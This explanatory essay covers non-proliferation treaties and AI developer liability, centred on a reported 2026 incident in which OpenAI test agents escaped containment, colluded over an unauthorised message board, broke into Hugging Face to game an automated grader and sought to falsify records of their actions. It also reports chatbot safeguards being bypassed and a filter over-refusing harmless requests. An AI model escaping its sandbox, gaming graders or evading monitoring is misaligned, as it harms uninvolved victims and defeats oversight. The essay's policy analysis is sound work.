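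In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do: the five that the treaty recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. Dozens of others have the money and skill to build a bomb. CSIS points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty's inspections.

The gap between Kennedy's forecast and the outcome is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the treaty worked. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban and had reason to stress the dangers of going without one. Many governments may have decided against building a bomb because it would cost too much or make them less safe.

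Researchers have used statistical studies to try to separate these explanations. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews a summary of 13 such studies. Six found that treaty members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The samples are small, and researchers disagree about when secret programmes began and ended, so classifying a few cases differently can change a study's result.

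The treaty's effect is also hard to measure because countries choose whether to join. A government that never wanted a bomb loses nothing by signing. Another may want one but sign under pressure from allies, then find that inspections make cheating too risky. A third may sign sincerely, and its later leaders may regret the decision but stay because they fear the reaction if they leave. All three appear in the data as members without bombs, but the treaty changed nothing in the first case and may have prevented a bomb in the other two. These cases are hard to tell apart because governments that want a bomb have strong reasons to hide it.

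Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt to deal with this problem. They estimated how likely each country was to join the treaty in each year, then compared members with non-members that looked similar. In their results, a non-member had a 6.65% chance per year of pursuing nuclear weapons, compared with 1.14% for a member. If those chances stayed the same for 20 years, 75% of such non-members would pursue a bomb, against about 20% of members. The comparison works only if the researchers measured everything that makes a country want a bomb, which they admit they could not. But they calculated that whatever they missed would need a very large influence to reverse the finding.

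The main rival explanation is American and Soviet power. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the superpowers colluded, each holding back its own allies. West Germany and Japan could do without nuclear weapons because the United States promised to defend them, and South Korea and Taiwan gave up their reprocessing plans under American pressure. This explains much of what happened during the Cold War, but less of why China, France, Argentina and Brazil joined in the 1990s, or why members agreed in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely.

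American pressure and inspections also depend on each other. The United States could threaten an ally only if it knew what the ally was doing, and inspectors are one source of that knowledge. Without American pressure, many of the inspectors' findings would have had no consequences. The treaty has probably reduced proliferation, mainly by making secret programmes easier to detect and stop, but nobody can say how many countries it kept from getting nuclear weapons.

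### North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. The inspectors' samples soon suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to visit two undisclosed waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze its main reactor, but the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, withdrew from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

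The inspectors detected North Korea's cheating a decade before its first test, but other governments failed to stop it. The case also shows that the treaty's withdrawal clause is weak, because a country can use the access to technology that membership brings to learn to handle nuclear material, then leave when it is ready to build a bomb. The Security Council imposed heavy sanctions after the 2006 test, but North Korea has kept its weapons.

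### Iran and the attacks of 2025 and 2026

Iran has stayed in the treaty. The IAEA exposed a large undeclared programme there in 2003, and its Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. A 2015 agreement limited Iran's uranium enrichment to 3.67% in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then exceeded the limit step by step. In February 2021 Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the rule requiring early notice of new plants.

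Inspectors still visited Iran's declared sites almost daily, so the agency knew a great deal about its uranium. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on June 13, 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60%, nearly all of which inspectors had verified. That stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. By the same idealised count used for the Paducah plant, uranium at 60% is more than 99% of the way to weapons grade.

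On June 12, 2025, the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States attacked them too on June 22. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law in July. The two sides agreed in September to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement over on November 20, when the Board passed another critical resolution. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that China, Russia and Niger voted against the November resolution and 12 members abstained.

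The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. Since then, inspectors have visited the Bushehr power station, in June and September, but none of Iran's other declared facilities, including those the 2025 bombing did not hit. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Western governments already considered earlier UN sanctions to be back in force, because European governments had revived them in September 2025 through a clause in the 2015 agreement designed so that no permanent member could veto their return.

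In a November 13 report, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. It did not know the location of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or of another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that there is little evidence of what Iran is doing now, although President Trump had said that the 2025 strikes "obliterated" its nuclear programme.

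Supporters of the attacks can argue, largely correctly, that inspections had only recorded Iran's progress. Enrichment to 60% does not in itself break the treaty, and the non-compliance finding concerned other matters. The attacks probably delayed the programme by destroying equipment, but they also ended inspections, which were the best source of information about a uranium stockpile small enough to hide. Israel's destruction of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 is a discouraging precedent because Iraq went on to build the secret programme that inspectors missed.

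The attacks may also make other governments less willing to be inspected. Iran accuses its enemies of using the IAEA's findings as legal cover for bombing, and it argues that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat. The IAEA rejects this argument, and Iran was failing to cooperate long before it was bombed. Still, a government that declares a plant gives inspectors, and through them other countries, its exact location and layout. If that information might help an attacker, governments have more reason not to declare their plants. They may also note that North Korea, which left the treaty and built a bomb, has not been attacked.

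### The 2026 review conference and the complaint of unequal treatment

Members meet every five years or so to review the treaty. In May 2026 the conference failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important obstacle was a sentence in the draft saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and also objected that an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its inspected sites had been dropped. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided, withdrew the draft rather than let one country take the blame for blocking it.

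Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also broke down over a single regional issue, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues. Following this advice might produce more agreed documents, but they could be nearly empty. By the last day of the 2026 conference, diplomats had already cut all mention of North Korea's programme, as well as a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. That treaty, the last between the two countries to limit long-range nuclear weapons, had expired in February. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds members still divided over disarmament, proliferation and peaceful uses.

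The failure of the UN talks did not change any country's obligations, and inspections continue. The greater danger is that countries without nuclear weapons will conclude that the treaty's bargain is unfair. Nine countries had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). That is far below the peak of about 70,000 in the 1980s, so the nuclear states can claim some progress. But some of them are now expanding their arsenals, and no treaty limits the two largest arsenals.

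Countries without nuclear weapons would share the consequences of a nuclear war without having any say over whether to start one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has reduced the number of governments that could impose this risk, but it has done little to make the existing nuclear states take the risk to other countries into account. Brazil has long declined to accept the Additional Protocol on inspections, partly because it does not want new obligations while the nuclear states neglect their own disarmament obligations.

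### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans biological weapons for all its members, including the great powers. In that respect it is fairer than the nuclear treaty. But it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of it operated behind a civilian organisation that also did legitimate medical work. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten tainted meat.

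American intelligence agencies suspected the laboratory but had no right to inspect it, and some Western scientists found the meat story plausible. A senior scientist from the programme defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed its scale. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had earlier given the official account some credence, then led a team that mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and livestock had died along the same line farther out. The Soviet government had hidden the cause for 13 years, although the accident happened in a large city and killed dozens of people.

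Biological facilities are harder to inspect than nuclear ones. Inspectors have no threshold amount to look for, like 8 kilograms of plutonium, because a government can grow a stockpile from a single vial. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also make a weapon. The United States gave similar reasons in 2001 when it rejected a draft inspection system. It said the system would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and its own defensive research.

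The objection has some force for a small programme but is less convincing for one like the Soviet Union's, whose dozens of sites and huge production lines would have been much harder to hide from inspectors with a right of entry. Inspectors might still have missed it at first, as nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's programme. But the International Atomic Energy Agency could learn from that failure and ask for more access, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no agency that could do the same.

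### Reactor safety

The Non-Proliferation Treaty addresses the harm nuclear technology can do when it works as intended, as in a weapon, but it sets no binding standards for reactor safety. IAEA inspectors at a power station count fuel and check seals. They have no authority to shut the reactor down if its emergency pumps do not work. The agency also publishes safety standards and sends expert teams to countries that invite them, but each government decides how strictly to regulate.

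The treaty may even increase the risk of accidents, because it promises members help with nuclear power, which tends to put reactors in more places. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety is supposed to reduce that risk. Its members report on their own safety measures and review one another's reports, but the convention imposes no detailed technical standards or penalties. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment to require plant designs that would limit radioactive releases, along with improvements to older plants. In 2015 the members could not agree on it and adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

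## The break-in at Hugging Face and liability for AI developers

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its AI models could attack computer systems. The models ran as agents, so they could run programs and take other actions without waiting for a person. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers and had no part in the test.

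According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the attack came from a research model that the company never planned to release. To learn what the model could do, OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated grader would judge their work. They believed the grader would check how they had reached their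 answers, but OpenAI reports that the grader did not, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They did not examine the earlier warning signs or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own research computers, so OpenAI's account is the main source for both.

By that account, an OpenAI team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp how serious this was. OpenAI also had software that monitors its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. But it improved that monitoring with the incident in mind, so the July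 version might have done worse.

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' skill at breaking into systems, and the harm occurred because its containment failed. The incident resembles a virus escaping from a laboratory more than a defective product injuring a customer. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

### Who bore the cost

The agents reached some of Hugging Face's internal data and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes rebuilding machines, replacing credentials and hiring outside forensic specialists. The company also advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts, so some of the work fell on them. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked Hugging Face's first attempts to analyse the attack because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Its staff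 instead used an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

The incident also hurt OpenAI. It used 3 million hours of processor time to investigate. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, values that time at $4 million to $15 million, though some of it may have come out of the existing research budget. OpenAI also paused some training, and it had to worry about how investors would react when it sold shares to the public. These are incentives to take care, but their strength depends on how much attention an incident attracts, which may have little to do with how much it harms outsiders.

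Hugging Face did not ask OpenAI for damages. TechSpot's *Hugging Face CEO isn't suing OpenAI* reports that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted records of what the agents had done, as well as computing power. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reports that he wanted $100 million worth of computing to help Hugging Face's wider community defend itself. As of late July, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request.

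A lawsuit would also have depended on OpenAI disclosing its role. When Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, after an alarm on its own systems, and announced it the next day. If the attacker had been a criminal using someone else's model, Hugging Face might never have learned which developer to sue.

### California's lawsuit

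California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. He claims that AI companies have a duty to develop their models "safely, transparently, responsibly, and in accordance with law" (complaint quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). When he subpoenaed OpenAI in October, he said that developers must prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks, including during testing and development (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)).

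According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He adds that OpenAI had warned about AI cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and that it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI can answer that it had tested the environment and that the agents used flaws nobody knew about. That is a good response to the claim that OpenAI could have predicted how the agents would escape, but a weaker one to the claim that it could have predicted that agents trained to break into systems might break out of their own.

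California alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. It also alleges a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the state's argument that unsafe testing could do more harm to companies, government bodies and people online than it is worth to society. This is close to the economist's comparison of social cost and benefit. The California Attorney General's Office objects in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments.

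Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). He also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant (IBTimes UK). OpenAI has told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, or $1.75 million if it counted each of the 700 agents in the attack as a violation. Neither sum would change the behaviour of a company that can spend several times as much investigating one incident. Profits from a model that OpenAI never sold would also be hard to identify. The order to change its practices matters most because it could work like a safety regulation for one company.

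OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic found three incidents of its own after the Hugging Face attack, which gives the first point some support. But American courts have long held that a whole industry's usual practice can be careless. OpenAI's reply is a better argument for rules that bind all developers than for leaving Hugging Face to pay for the damage. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

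### Reporting rules and a request to stop

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already requires developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, to report some dangers. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of such risks from models they use internally. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation but do not compensate victims.

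The law defines such incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody is hurt or killed. A catastrophe must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the rule on deception could plausibly have applied. The agents did look for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, but they wanted to fool the grader. The state could therefore fail to learn of many near misses unless it investigates, as Bonta did, or developers report them voluntarily.

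Public Citizen and other nonprofits want the courts to go much further. On November 12 they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that month in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* that they rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. An order to stop would address whether to develop the technology at all, a decision that negligence law barely touches. But it would also sacrifice the technology's benefits and leave foreign developers free to continue. Judges may well prefer to leave such a large decision to Congress, which is considering several bills on frontier AI.

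### Negligence and strict liability

Hugging Face would have had an unusually good negligence case against OpenAI, because OpenAI has described a precaution it had but did not use. In most AI accidents, the victim would have to identify the missing precaution without the developer's help, and experts disagree about which precautions work.

Law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that developers should be strictly liable. He says nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so a company can follow every established practice and still build a dangerous system. Negligence law requires nothing beyond those practices. Under strict liability, a developer pays for all the harm it causes, so it has a reason to invent better practices, and courts do not have to decide what reasonable care means for a new technology.

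Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would use liability mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives, and they worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil replies that strict liability would deter only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise the benefits to outsiders. The reply works if the subsidies go to the same projects that the liability discourages, but existing AI subsidies may not go to those projects.

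Strict liability does little about harm that a court cannot connect to a developer. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes a model that its competitors learn from. Another company feels pressure to hurry, takes less care and causes an accident. The publisher contributed to the accident, but no court would make it pay. Criminal misuse raises the problem of proof that Hugging Face faced in July, and the attacker has good reason to hide which model they used.

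### Damages for near misses

Neither negligence nor strict liability solves the judgment-proof problem, and human extinction would leave nobody to sue. Weil's answer is to charge for the catastrophe before it happens. When an AI system does a limited amount of harm in a way that reveals a risk of something far worse, the victims would receive punitive damages for that larger risk. Each plaintiff's share, as he sets it out in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is:

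*S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)*

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for. *C_P* is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and *C_T* is all the payable harm the developer could expect to cause. *E_P* measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, *E_P* is 1. If the same precautions cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, *E_P* is 0.2. *E_A* is the average of this measure across all payable harm.

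Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. A jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so *N* is $2 billion. If all the injuries are equally linked to that risk, each participant receives 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million, on top of the $100,000.

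Now suppose that deception caused only 50 of the injuries, with an *E_P* of 1, and an ordinary dosing error caused the other 50, with an *E_P* of 0.2. The average *E_P* is 0.6, so each deceived participant would receive about $33 million and each of the others about $6.7 million. The developer still pays $2 billion, but it now gains more from preventing deception than from preventing dosing errors. Without this adjustment, a company might eliminate its small, embarrassing accidents and leave the catastrophic risk unchanged.

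The $2 billion total is right only if the near miss was certain to happen. Weil defines *C_T* as expected harm, but suggests estimating it from the harm that the system has actually done. If the trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong in this way, a developer facing a $2 billion award would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To make it pay in full on average, the award has to rise as near misses become rarer:

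| Chance of the near miss | Expected payable harm (*C_T*) | Punitive damages for each participant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 million | $20 million | $2 billion |
| 10% | $1 million | $200 million | $20 billion |
| 1% | $100,000 | $2 billion | $200 billion |

A firm with $50 billion could pay the full award only if the chance of a near miss was at least 4%. Below that, the firm would again be judgment-proof. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly when warnings are unlikely.

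The award also depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows how to measure. If experts put it at one in 50,000 instead of one in 500, the total in Weil's example falls from $2 billion to $20 million. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive would cost the developer more than $100 billion, at the $13 million per life that American transport regulators use. Weil proposes estimating the probability by testing whether a model could cause each kind of disaster and how likely it would be to do so.

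He argues that regulators need the same estimate, and that a jury is better placed to make it because jurors have seen how the system failed. But he also says experts should judge the risk from what the developer could have known beforehand, using the accident only to choose which dangers to examine. This is fair to developers, but it removes much of the jury's advantage over regulators.

The Hugging Face attack looks like the kind of case Weil had in mind. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, calls it a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and fears it may be the last. Yet Hugging Face chose not to sue, so no jury will award it punitive damages. Had it sued, existing law would have required it to prove malice or recklessness to win them, and courts are reluctant to award many times the actual loss. Legislatures could change both rules. The prospect of a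 multibillion-dollar award might then persuade victims to sue.

### Insurance and deposits

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A company that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy its model. To cover accidents like the one at Hugging Face, the requirement would have to begin before testing.

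Insurers have sometimes made their customers safer. In the nineteenth century, American insurers sent engineers to inspect the steam boilers they covered. Boilers exploded often enough for the insurers to learn why, and inspectors could see defects such as corroded plates. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, compares such successes with failures. Insurers have enforced safety codes, audited customers and paid for safety research. They have also underpriced risks to win business, and encouraged customers to comply only on paper or hide information that might be used against them in court.

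Trout argues that insurers improve safety only when their efforts more than make up for the carelessness that insurance encourages. He expects the least benefit where a product harms its buyers, since they can already punish the seller by going elsewhere. He thinks insurers could do more to prevent catastrophes that hurt outsiders, particularly in a young industry whose overconfident founders are racing for market share.

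Trout doubts that the market will realise this potential without help. He favours an insurance requirement limited to catastrophic risks, with one specialised insurer covering the few leading developers. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, owned by its customers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through its own insurance subsidiary, since that would leave the risk inside the company. A mutual would give each developer a stake in the others' safety, much as shared premiums and peer inspections do for American reactor owners.

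The proposal is attractive, but Trout's employer might profit from such a requirement. The insurer would also have no catastrophic AI losses from which to calculate a premium. Records of near misses are the best substitute. An insurer could learn far more from OpenAI's 80 incidents than from a history of no claims, if competitors were willing to share such records. It could use them to decide which precautions to demand, even if it could not tell whether the chance of a catastrophe was 1% or 0.01%. It still could not pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, so it would have to limit its cover and leave the rest of the loss with the public.

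A government could instead require developers to post a deposit, as American states do with mining companies that will have to restore the land. The developer would get the deposit back if it caused no harm. With its own money at stake, it would have more incentive to be careful than if it were insured. But a $1 billion deposit wouldn't cover harm beyond $1 billion, and small developers may not be able to raise that much. The government would also have to decide how long to hold the money, because a thief might misuse a stolen model years after the developer had stopped using it.

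### Taxes

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to share AI's costs and gains more evenly, and to pay for oversight. Taxes are also easier to pass in the United States, because Congress can approve them with a simple majority, while most other laws need 60 votes in the Senate.

Few current proposals would charge developers for accidents. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time tax, paid in company stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly would collect contributions from technology firms for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Virginia lawmakers have approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use. None of these would charge OpenAI less for running its monitoring software. The electricity tax, for example, would barely change, because a careful test uses about as much electricity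 as a careless one.

Weil thinks taxes suit climate change better than AI. A ton of carbon dioxide does roughly the same damage whoever emits it, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, the danger of each decision is hard to measure in advance, but he expects victims will more often be able to trace the harm afterwards. That is a good reason not to rely on a tax to make developers careful, but a tax could still be justified as a way to pay for inspectors, who are useful even if the tax rate is only roughly right.

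### Compulsory testing

Economic models partly support combining liability with tests. Guerreiro and colleagues first found that the combination worked well, but favoured staged approval once they assumed that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. Such optimism would weaken Weil's proposal as much as it would weaken any tax on risk. Weil would reply that regulators also have to guess at the danger, and to do so earlier. Each side is right about the other's weakness, which supports Shavell's division of labour between liability and regulation.

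But in these models, a test reveals danger before outsiders are exposed to it, whereas at Hugging Face the test itself caused the harm. A law that required more testing of dangerous capabilities could therefore cause more such accidents unless it also set standards for containment. Biologists already follow such standards, which are stricter for more dangerous pathogens. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all tests in which models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools, but the company set this rule itself and can change it.

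## Limits on the release and spread of frontier AI models

The break-in at Hugging Face came from a test that went wrong. A frontier model that works as its developer intended can also harm outsiders if malicious people gain access to it.

The easiest way to gain access to a frontier model's dangerous capabilities is to become a customer. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, bypassed the safeguards on four popular chatbots and got information useful for an attack from each within 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

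A thief who copied a model's parameters could remove the safeguards altogether. A trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Abdul Qadeer Khan needed years and a network of suppliers to turn stolen centrifuge designs into enriched uranium, but someone with a stolen model needs only enough computers to run it.

Rivals can also develop the same ability independently. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that an OpenAI model soon performed about as well. Much of this skill comes from models' general progress in programming and working without supervision, so a developer may produce it without trying to.

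The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models in cyberattack skills by six to ten months. By early 2026 it measured a shorter lag, though it warned that open-weight developers might not match the most recent advances as quickly. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't take them back or make anyone keep the safeguards.

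### Evidence from cyberattacks in 2026

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. It expected no model released in 2026 to break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1 it announced that two models had broken in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, AISI had reported that the best model completed a much easier network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

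The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so an attacker who failed once could easily afford to try again. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) cautions that the network was small and had no staff watching for intruders, and that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

AISI had also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models. The test is therefore a poorer guide to what an ordinary customer could do with GPT-6.2 Astra than to what someone could do with a stolen copy or an open-weight model of equal ability. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects such open-weight models during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. If he is right, organisations have between a few weeks and about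 thirteen months to prepare.

Criminals are already using weaker models. On November 24 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, which they ran on cheap open models or illegally resold access. It found nothing new in the attacks except their speed, low cost and persistence, and thought that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them (CyberScoop, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). That is reassuring for well-run organisations but doesn't help people who depend on organisations with weaker security. According to Engadget, an AI-powered attack put some of the British welfare ministry's online services out of action for days. People who use such services have no say in how the ministry protects its computers or how a developer releases its models.

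### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

President Trump responded to Mythos on June 2, 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may help the government choose those partners. The order describes this framework as voluntary and states that it authorises no licensing requirement.

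On June 9 Anthropic released a new model in two versions: Fable 5 for the public, with heavy safeguards, and Mythos 5 for selected organisations that defend software, with fewer. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company under export-control rules to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both versions for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

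The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past some of Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the demonstration. Those models included Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which an order to Anthropic could not restrict.

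Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Less public evidence supports the government's side. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". On the public evidence, the order did little to keep dangerous abilities from attackers, though officials may have known something they did not publish.

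While the controls were in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first such request before a launch. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened the model to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said this kind of arrangement should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

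The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it burdens ordinary users by refusing harmless programming requests more often. In July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for general release.

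### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The phrase appears in the title of his article for the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the full argument. Conner argues that no single step created a licence, but that other developers could hardly treat a government request as optional after Anthropic lost its product. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had reached the same view in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

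The description fits what happened that month. The government withdrew Fable, attached conditions to its return and decided who could use GPT-5.6 first. But the government lacked the rest of a licensing system. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to require proliferation assessments, it took public comments and published its reasons, so critics could show where those reasons were weak. Anthropic, by contrast, said the letter it received gave no details of the security concern.

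The legal basis is also uncertain. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a compulsory permit system without a statute and that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt. A voluntary framework backed by the threat of export controls is harder to challenge because a company that gives in has nothing to take to court.

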